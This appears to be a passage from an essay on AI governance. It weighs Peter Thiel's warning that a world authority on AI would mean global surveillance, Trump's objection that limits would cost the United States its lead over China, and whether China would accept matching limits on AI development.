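Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, is the best-known public opponent of a world authority. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he said that people's default answer to every threat to humanity's survival is a world government. For AI, he thought this would mean controlling all the world's computers and recording what everyone types. He described the danger in Christian terms, saying the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about the end of the world and promising to prevent it.

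Without the theology, this is close to Caplan's fear of a permanent tyranny, with the added claim that people who were frightened enough would hand over power willingly. That claim has some force, since even supporters of an authority expect that only an accident could create one, and frightened people may not insist on limits to its power. Thiel's description fits some proposals much better than others. Registering large groups of AI chips doesn't require recording keystrokes, but if efficiency gains eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, enforcing a ban might require something quite like what he describes.

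Trump instead objects that limits would make the United States lose its lead. In Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*, he says he doesn't "mind guardrails" but opposes any regulation that would put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". This is a strong objection to rules that bind only American companies, but a much weaker one to an agreement that binds China equally, unless he doubts that anyone could enforce it there.

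Trump may also value the lead in AI too highly to trade it away. At the press conference where he announced joint guardrails, he said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a government that puts enough value on winning alone never has a reason to hold back. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in the Global Times report, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage. It could do both with a hotline or a testing standard, but that would be much harder with a cap on training, which would stop the leader from moving further ahead.

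Supporters of a race add that China wouldn't slow down anyway. They have some grounds for this, because the Chinese accounts of the two summits record general support for human control but no offer to limit China's own development. Trump claimed in September that Beijing, like him, wanted to leave the technology as it was. But the Chinese government has had little reason to offer limits while the United States rejects global governance, tightens chip controls and says that it intends to win. China may be silent because it is determined to race, or because it is waiting to see whether the United States is serious. A specific American proposal with equal limits and a way to check them would help show which. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
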